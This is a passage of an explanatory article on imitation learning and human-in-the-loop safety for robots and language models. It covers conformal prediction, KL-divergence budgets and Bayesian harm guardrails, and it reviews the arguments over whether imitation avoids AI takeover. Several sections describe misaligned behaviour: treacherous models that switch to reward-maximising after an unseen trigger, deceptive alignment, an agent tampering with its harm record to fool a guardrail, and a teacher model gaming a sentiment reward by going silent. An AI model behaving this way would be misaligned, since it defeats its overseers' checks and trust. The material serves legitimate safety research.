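| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 24/100 | 4.00 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 48/100 | 1.73 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 57/100 | 1.15 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 73/100 | 1.35 | 20/20 |

SafeDAgger did much worse here than in the driving simulator. ThriftyDAgger did best, but its handovers were long. Even after training, the person took about a fifth of all the actions.

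The group also trained a physical surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 when it could hand control to a person, which it did an average of 0.40 times per attempt. Behaviour cloning never succeeded. Both tests were small. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in 20 attempts rule out only failure rates above 14%, and 15 successes in 15 attempts rule out only rates above 18%.

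No theorem covers ThriftyDAgger, and the existing theorems would guarantee very little about a robot like this one. Its camera image consists of 12,288 numbers, and with that many input dimensions, Plaut and colleagues' bound for avoiding catastrophe allows a query on practically every one of the 1,500 training steps. In successful attempts, the person actually made about a quarter of the actions during training and 2.4% afterwards. But nothing limits the harm if the robot meets a danger that neither of its two estimates detects.

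### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold that does come with a guarantee. Suppose a language model plans a kitchen robot's actions and gives each possible next action a probability. For an error target of 15%, the method works as follows:

1. Collect 400 example tasks, called calibration cases, and have a person mark the right action in each.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means the model did not expect the right action.
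3. Calculate $(400+1)\times0.85 = 340.85$ and round up to 341. The 341st smallest score is the threshold.
4. For a new task, list every action whose score, again 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.
5. If exactly one action passes, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

If the threshold is 0.8, an action passes when its probability is at least 0.2. Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both pass, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl passes, and the robot takes it without asking.

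The guarantee requires the 400 calibration cases and the new task to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the 401 is equally likely. The right action's score in the new task is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 401, so the chance that it is within the threshold is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. If the person always picks the right action when it is on the list, the robot chooses correctly at least 85% of the time.

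The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold. A poor model gets high scores on the calibration cases, which raises the threshold, so more actions pass and the robot asks more often.

The 85% is an average over tasks. If 10% of tasks involve a metal bowl, the robot could choose wrongly in all of them and still meet its target. The 85% is also an average over possible calibration sets. About 1% of calibration sets of size 400 would give a true success rate below roughly 81%. To be 99% sure that a particular set gives at least 85%, developers have to use about the 357th smallest score instead.

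### KnowNo

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built this method into a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. The score of a task with several steps is the worst score of any step, so the guarantee covers the entire sequence.

In one test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target of choosing a correct plan in 85% of trials. It did so in 87% and asked for help in 67%. Without help, it would have planned correctly in 62%. In another test, an arm sorted toy food over several steps, with a target of 75%. It planned correctly in 76% of trials but asked for help at least once in 92%.

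These results are much closer to their guarantee than any in worst-case theory, where the bounds often exceed the measured figures by many orders of magnitude. But the guarantee covers only the choice of action. The kitchen robot's plans were correct 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of its tasks because a robot can fail to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly.

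Ren and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 as the planner, without running the robot. It judged the options less accurately, but the success rate was again 87% because it asked for help more often, 86% of the time.

Exchangeability held in these experiments because the group drew calibration and test tasks from the same distribution. A household that buys a new appliance or starts giving different instructions would break the assumption. The guarantee would then not apply until the developers collected new calibration cases, which took the group between 1.5 and 4 hours for each set of 400. An adversary who chose the robot's instructions could break the assumption from the start.

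### A threshold that adapts

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the assumption of exchangeability. Their method adjusts the threshold after every case. Let $a_t$ be the error level that the method uses to set its threshold in round $t$, and let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the list omits the right action and 0 otherwise. For a target of 15%, the update is

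$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\gamma\,(0.15-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

With the step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers $a_t$ by 0.00425, which makes later lists longer, and each success raises it by 0.00075, which makes them shorter.

The level cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, the method lists every possible action and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the method lists nothing and is certain to miss. So $a_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all the updates from a start of 0.15 then gives

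$$0.15\,T-171\;\le\;\text{misses in } T \text{ rounds}\;\le\;0.15\,T+31 .$$

Over 10,000 rounds, there are between 1,329 and 1,531 misses for any model and any sequence of cases, including one chosen by an adversary.

However, the guarantee does not apply to any particular decision. A method that ignored its inputs, listed every action in 17 rounds out of 20 and listed nothing in the other three would also have an error rate of 15%. An adversary could make the misses fall on the most dangerous tasks. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the stream. For a robot that can start a fire, it has the same weakness as a regret bound.

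### When the demonstrator changes

The adaptive method needs to know the right answer after every round, but a robot sees what the demonstrator would do only when it asks or when the person steps in. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, extended a closely related method to this case. Their robot puts an interval around its own intended movement and tries to make the interval wide enough to contain the demonstrator's. If $q_t$ is the width on one side, α the target error rate and $p_t$ the chance of seeing the demonstrator's action, the update after an observation is

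$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha).$$

The width stays the same when there is no observation. If feedback comes a fifth of the time, each observation counts five times as much to make up for the missing ones.

The resulting system, ConformalDAgger, asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. In a simulation, the demonstrator moved a cup to one place for several episodes and then switched to another. The demonstrator's share of the actions had been about 20%. In the first episode after the switch, it rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger. An ensemble can miss such a change because all its networks learned from the old demonstrations and may still predict similar actions. Zhao and colleagues got a similar result when the operator of a real robot arm wiping a whiteboard switched from straight strokes to zigzags. After retraining,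 the arm made clearer zigzags with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger.

ConformalDAgger detected the change only because it received some feedback even when its estimated uncertainty was low. In both experiments, the demonstrator intervened with a fixed 20% probability, much like the random audits in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run share of intervals that miss the demonstrator's action approaches α for any sequence. This can hold only on average over the random arrival of feedback, because the interval would never change in a run where no feedback arrived. They acknowledge that real deployments are finite, and their algorithm resets the interval at the start of every episode. The theorem doesn't limit how often the robot acts wrongly without asking, which depends on a second threshold that the group tuned by hand.

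### Trials in 2026

Recent work mostly tries to get more out of each intervention. In *UniIntervene* (2026), an automated agent handled some of the interventions while a real robot arm learned five tasks by reinforcement learning. Compared with an earlier method, HiL-SERL, average success rose by 8.6% and human interventions fell by 57%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps training the agent alongside the robot on tasks such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, with a human override as a separate safety layer. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) bases handovers on general-purpose models' estimates of task progress.

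A robot can ask a stronger AI model for help instead of asking a person. The robot in *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) succeeded in every episode in which it did not ask. When the researchers made it continue alone from the points where it had first asked, it succeeded 77.63% of the time. So it asked at harder moments, but often when it did not need to. On one group of tasks, it asked in 38% of episodes, although it succeeded alone from those points 95.79% of the time.

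*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained a policy to decide when an exploring robot should request help. In offline simulation, the robot made more progress per request with this policy than with fixed thresholds. It also explored 7.7 square metres more after an intervention than when it continued alone in closely matched conditions.

Intervention rates like these are hard to compare across systems. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that they are very sensitive to calibration and the choice of threshold, and recommends reporting them with the calibration data.

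### The person who answers

The proofs usually assume that a query gets an instant, correct answer. In Zhang and Cho's simulator, the program could take over immediately. A person has to look up and understand the scene before steering, and a car at 50 miles per hour covers 22 metres each second. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicted errors one second ahead, with similar results, but a second is very little time for someone who has been doing something else.

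*CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that EnsembleDAgger reduces the delay by having the person supply an action at every step, even when the robot doesn't need one. But Zhang and Cho warn that constant labelling quickly exhausts people. They add that people drive badly when the car does not respond to their steering, which makes the labels worse.

Frequent interruptions also have a cost. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on a person as

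$$\text{burden}=\text{handovers}\times(\text{switching time}+\text{length of each handover}).$$

During training on the peg task, SafeDAgger handed control to the person more often than ThriftyDAgger did, but for shorter periods. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger uses less of the person's time only if each switch takes more than about eight time steps.

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With SafeDAgger, the averages were 3.0 tasks and 17.7 pairs. Participants found SafeDAgger's constant interruptions, and the continuous watching that HG-DAgger requires, more frustrating and mentally demanding than ThriftyDAgger. Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants controlled a robot for 179 of the 350 time steps, so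 six robots would take up all of one person's time.

Christiano worries that many systems could stop to ask for help at the same time. Waymo's driverless taxis did this on a small scale during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dead signals on the Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to traffic congestion. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called this an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet and society, noted that some of the taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote helpers treat each car separately.

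The person's answers can also be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot operation supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. When they corrected it, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. They tended to step in when the robot stalled, so a robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong goal might get no correction.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The car asked for help at the right moment, but the assistant replied "No", according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new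 incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

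## Language models that imitate human text

Unlike a robot that can call a person who knows its task, a language model learns from the writing of millions of people and cannot query any of them about what they would write next.

### Pretraining as imitation

In pretraining, a network learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. The situation is the text so far, the decision is the next token, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text.

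Pretraining is only the first stage of training for the leading models of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports changes ranging from what the pretraining data contains to how outputs are graded during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by software) as training data. So these models first learn to imitate text, some of it generated by software, and reinforcement learning then changes their behavior.

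The online guarantees fit this process badly because gradient descent trains a single network, so there are no other candidate models whose disagreement could trigger a query.

There is often nobody to query, either. When a customer asks the email assistant about a product launched last week, nobody who wrote the pretraining text has been in that situation. The company can pay an employee to answer, but then the employee is the demonstrator, and a guarantee about matching the employee does not cover what the model copied from everyone else.

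Online learners also have to keep learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that developers normally freeze a leading model's weights when they deploy it, and that its "memory" is a separate database. Cursor's coding models are an exception because they are retrained frequently. If a certain wording gets a frozen model to approve a fraudulent refund, it will work equally well every time it is reused.

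Finally, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not any person would have written them. Even a perfect bound on pretraining error would therefore not limit how much the finished assistant's outputs differ from what people would write.

### A budget for departing from the imitator

Developers can limit this last problem by penalising the model for moving away from the pretrained imitator, called the base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, wrote that all the leading language models of the time used such a penalty. It is based on the KL divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\beta$:

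$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log_2\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is everything the system writes in an episode and the unit is bits. If the base policy would never write something, any policy with a finite divergence from it won't write it either.

The divergence penalty gives much less protection against conduct that is merely very unlikely. Suppose the base policy has a $2^{-20}$ chance, about one in a million, of granting every demand a customer makes. The new policy can make this certain by copying the base policy conditioned on granting every demand. Each such episode becomes $2^{20}$ times as likely, so the divergence is 20 bits, however long the episode is. Over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token. If the penalty is 0.1 units of reward per bit, and granting every demand earns an extra 0.01 units per reply, the extra reward equals the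 penalty after 200 replies.

This would be less of a problem if the base policy gave such probabilities only to things that people do one time in a million. But an imitator with limited data must also give some probability to things its demonstrator would never do. Suppose the employee would never empty the company's account, and the imitator gives this a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence of the employee from the imitator, which pretraining is meant to reduce, is only 0.0014 bits. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the employee.

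Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator is especially exposed in new situations. Its candidates are all the computable ones, and each extra bit of program length halves a candidate's prior weight. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the start of the year 2030. For every candidate, the class also contains a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ and afterwards follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The variant's program is longer by at most

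$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(c)+d$$

bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the reward function $U$, for recognising $E$, and for a number $c$ that the search for a good policy needs, and $d$ is a constant. No data from before 2030 can distinguish the variant from the original, so it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. When 2030 starts, a reinforcement learner can switch to the near-optimal policy for a total of about Δ bits. If Δ is 200 and the assistant goes on to write a billion tokens, that is 0.0000002 bits per token.

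The variants are treacherous models, and an imitator that acts on its own probabilities would almost never follow them. Reinforcement learning selects for them because they earn more reward. Earning near-maximal reward is dangerous if the reward is slightly wrong, or if the surest way to keep earning it is to stop people from interfering.

More demonstrations hardly help. Some simple events occur during them, so $E$ has to be a little more complicated, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

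Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation is the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event. Under a limit on it, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the base policy perfectly copies the demonstrator. A limit of 1% would let the assistant empty the account in up to one episode in a hundred.

### A teacher who stops talking

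Real language models are not ideal Bayesians, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open model. One copy played a student. A second system, starting from the same base model, played a teacher and earned more reward when a small sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for the whole conversation.

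With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing so that more replies would fit. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time.

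With a 10-nat budget, a model can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers thought it implausible that the teacher repeatedly said nothing in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%.

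The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify a simple behaviour that the demonstrators hardly ever showed. But it involved only three agents with the larger budget and three with the smaller, after the researchers discarded a fourth that had learned too little. It also did not test whether the policies with the highest rewards tend to be simple, which the theorem requires for the switch to use little of the budget.

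### A more cautious base policy

The proposed remedy is to replace the base policy with the Bayesian imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its top models. Call its probabilities $\nu$ and those of the true model $\mu$. While the true model is in the top set, $\nu(x)\le\mu(x)$ for every $x$, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any policy that stays within a divergence budget measured against the cautious imitator also stays within that budget when measured against the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator is an employee who would offer a voucher with probability 0.20, and the lowest probability in the top set is 0.05. A policy of always offering the voucher diverges from the cautious imitator by 4.3 bits and from the employee by 2.3 bits.

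Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". If the demonstrators would never attempt something, no policy with a finite budget will attempt it. The remedy is much weaker for things the demonstrators might do rarely, because it only restores the protection of a KL budget around the demonstrator. If the employee has a one-in-a-million chance of approving a ruinous transfer, a budget of 20 bits still allows a policy that is certain to approve it. Keeping the policy's chance below 1% with that budget would require the employee's own chance to be below about $10^{-604}$. Without reinforcement learning, the cautious imitator is at most twice as likely as the employee to make any given decision, so adding an optimiser greatly weakens the guarantee.

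The group suggests that an ensemble might be a step towards a practical version of this imitator, but is reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. The cautious imitator's probabilities can also be so low that no action fits the budget, in which case the system has to ask for help.

### Checking each action against the worst plausible model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same top set to check actions that a separate agent proposes. Here the candidates are models of the world, each of which predicts the probability that an action will cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if any candidate in the top set predicts a probability above a limit $C$. The agent does not have to imitate anyone, so the idea could apply to a language model trained with rewards.

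Suppose three candidates with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 estimate the risk of a transfer at 0.1%, 0.2% and 30%. The weighted average is about 3.1%, so with a 5% limit, a guardrail that used the average would allow the transfer. If all three are in the top set, the cautious guardrail uses 30% and blocks the transfer.

The guarantee follows from the theorem that the true model is likely to stay in the top set. If its prior weight is $w$ and the caution parameter α is below $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

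$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{action, truth})\;\le\;\max_{i\,\in\,\text{top set}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{action, candidate } i)$$

at every step and for every possible action. The data can depend on earlier actions. If the data are instead independent draws from one distribution, a less conservative rule is enough. It multiplies each candidate's weight by its predicted harm and uses the prediction of the candidate with the highest product. That rule is guaranteed to be safe only after some finite amount of data, and the theorem does not specify how much.

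Both results require exact posterior weights and a set of candidate models that includes the true one. Someone also has to provide information about what counts as harm. The limit applies to each action separately, so the total risk grows with the number of actions. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a true risk of 10%, has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

The group tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions, each with ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 possibilities, determined which features earned rewards. If a reward went above a certain level, the game "exploded" and ended, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. The game was meant to resemble a business in which profit conflicts with safety.

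With a very low α, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the candidates' predictions. With that simpler guardrail, the agent never died when $C$ was low enough. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α below 0.00005. At much higher values, the cautious guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When an action's true risk was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it.

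The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. One candidate may predict whether harm occurs, while another predicts only whether it is recorded. Their predictions are the same until tampering first succeeds, so both stay in the top set until then if α is low enough. If the first candidate counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once tampering has succeeded, the data favour the second candidate, which is wrong.

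Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to estimate the posterior and how to find the most alarming plausible candidate quickly enough. Some simple candidates may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, which could prevent the agent from acting. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent may learn to exploit the network's errors. In later work with Ebtekar, Cohen built the caution into the agent's prior instead, but that agent is not computable either.

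### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Much simpler methods can teach a language model to abstain. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) estimates how reliably a model answers each training question by sampling five answers and checking them against the right one. If all five are wrong, it adds an "I don't know" marker after the correct answer in the training example. It gives more weight in training to questions the model usually gets right.

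The researchers applied this to Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, and tested it on general, medical and science questions. They report how often the marker was justified and how many correct answers received it needlessly. Together with the overall accuracy, these figures also determine the share of unmarked answers that were wrong:

| Test | Marked answers that were wrong | Correct answers marked needlessly | Unmarked answers that were wrong |
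|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 92% | 11% | about 54% |
| MedQA (medical) | 91% | 22% | about 73% |
| SciQ (science) | 78% | 4% | about 33% |

The marker usually indicates a wrong answer, but unmarked answers are often wrong too. A KWIK learner must be accurate whenever it does not abstain, and this model falls far short of that. Larger models would answer more of the questions correctly, but the method would still provide no bound.

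*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model answers each question ten times and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". Another model groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten share its meaning, and for "unsure" otherwise. Correct answers earn a separate reward, because the model could otherwise earn rewards by repeating the same wrong answer. The training also includes a KL penalty.

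A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.8 out of 100 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions unlike its training data. The score combines how well the model keeps correct answers with how well it abstains when appropriate. The best alternative scored 65.0. On questions like those in training, the model scored 74.3, below the 79.0 scored by an earlier method. Agreement among ten answers from one model is weaker evidence than agreement among independently trained models, because all ten answers can repeat the same misconception.

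Conformal prediction can use any such confidence score to bound the chance of a confident wrong answer. Suppose a company has 999 test questions with known answers. It chooses the lowest confidence cutoff at which at most 49 of the model's answers are both above the cutoff and wrong. If the next question is exchangeable with the test questions, the chance that the model's answer is both above the cutoff and wrong is at most $(49+1)/1000$, or 5%.

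This 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. A model that answered only one question in ten could get half of its answers wrong and still meet the target.

### The case that imitation won't cause extinction

Imitation might be much safer than other ways of building advanced AI, even without a numerical guarantee. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that it is in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. They also respond to six arguments others have made against this view.

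Three of these arguments suppose that part of the imitator pursues its own goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction requires deciding what to think about, so the imitator may contain a part that pursues accuracy and would seize resources to improve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part only needs to predict how its choices affect the present computation. It has never observed its choices affecting anything else, and a model that included effects on the outside world would be more complicated.

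Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a person's planning must be able to plan. The reply is that computing a plan does not carry it out. If the imitator simulates someone planning to order computers by email, the plan exists in its memory, but nobody has sent the emails.

Evan Hubinger and others described deceptive alignment in 2019. Applied to imitation, this means a network contains a planner that imitates people well during training, so that training won't change it, and then pursues another goal once in use. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this planner would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating. It would add nothing to accuracy, so training would gradually repurpose its parameters. They admit that this argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive. They also doubt that the planner would expect its world to continue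 after the next training update. This second argument seems weaker for language models, whose training text includes many accounts of how developers train and deploy such systems.

The other three arguments suppose that the imitator misinterprets its data. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that simulated beings, like those in Rohin Shah's example, might reproduce human data. Cohen and Hutter point out that the beings would have to choose our world from some range of worlds worth manipulating. A candidate that draws a world from the same range without simulating any beings fits the data equally well and is simpler.

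David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that human behaviour is clearly not optimal, and that a candidate that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few is needlessly complicated. Their reply is compatible with Cohen's theorem about KL budgets, even though the theorem relies on candidates that switch to optimal behaviour. A candidate with a weight of $2^{-200}$ hardly affects a system that acts on the imitator's probabilities, but it can determine what a system that searches for reward does.

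The last argument comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to predict that it is a character who takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could describe a takeover in a story but not supply a plan that would work in reality.

Their main argument is convincing about what a good imitator would usually do, but less convincing about what people would do with total control, because nobody has ever had it. The argument also doesn't rule out someone taking control without wanting humanity to die out, which would still be a disaster. An imitator that is good on average could also depart from human behavior in rare cases. If it did something inhuman in one conversation in a million, that would happen about a thousand times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations.

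The conclusion also applies only to pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat pure imitators differently from reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk. The leading models of 2026 combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so the argument covers their pretraining but not the finished systems.

### Problems that no author has solved

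Pure imitation may also be too limited for the work people want from advanced AI. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a frozen imitator can copy what a person can do today but not how the person will learn over the coming years. He gives the example of a network trained to imitate another system as it learns an Atari game over a million steps. The learning system changes its weights at each step, and the frozen imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes without changing its own weights.

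An ideal Bayesian could do this, because its hypothesis class includes every learning algorithm. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can represent only what its fixed weights can compute. Byrnes predicts that a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed could not make progress in the subject from a textbook in its prompt. A person would need weeks of study to become familiar enough with the ideas in the early chapters to understand the later ones.

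Commenters objected that a model can write notes to itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write more useful ones. Byrnes replied that the notes would be just as unintelligible to the model as the textbook, but nobody in the discussion had run the experiment.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so language models can go beyond the answers in their training text. But Astra also learned from rewards, so its success does not show that imitation alone would have been enough. Solving a problem is also different from mastering a new field over several years.

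Developers may soon give deployed models the ability to keep learning. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. If such a model learned from a demonstrator's answers, it would meet one condition of the online guarantees that frozen models do not meet. If it learned from rewards, it could gradually stop behaving like the people it first imitated, and the argument that imitation is safe would no longer apply.
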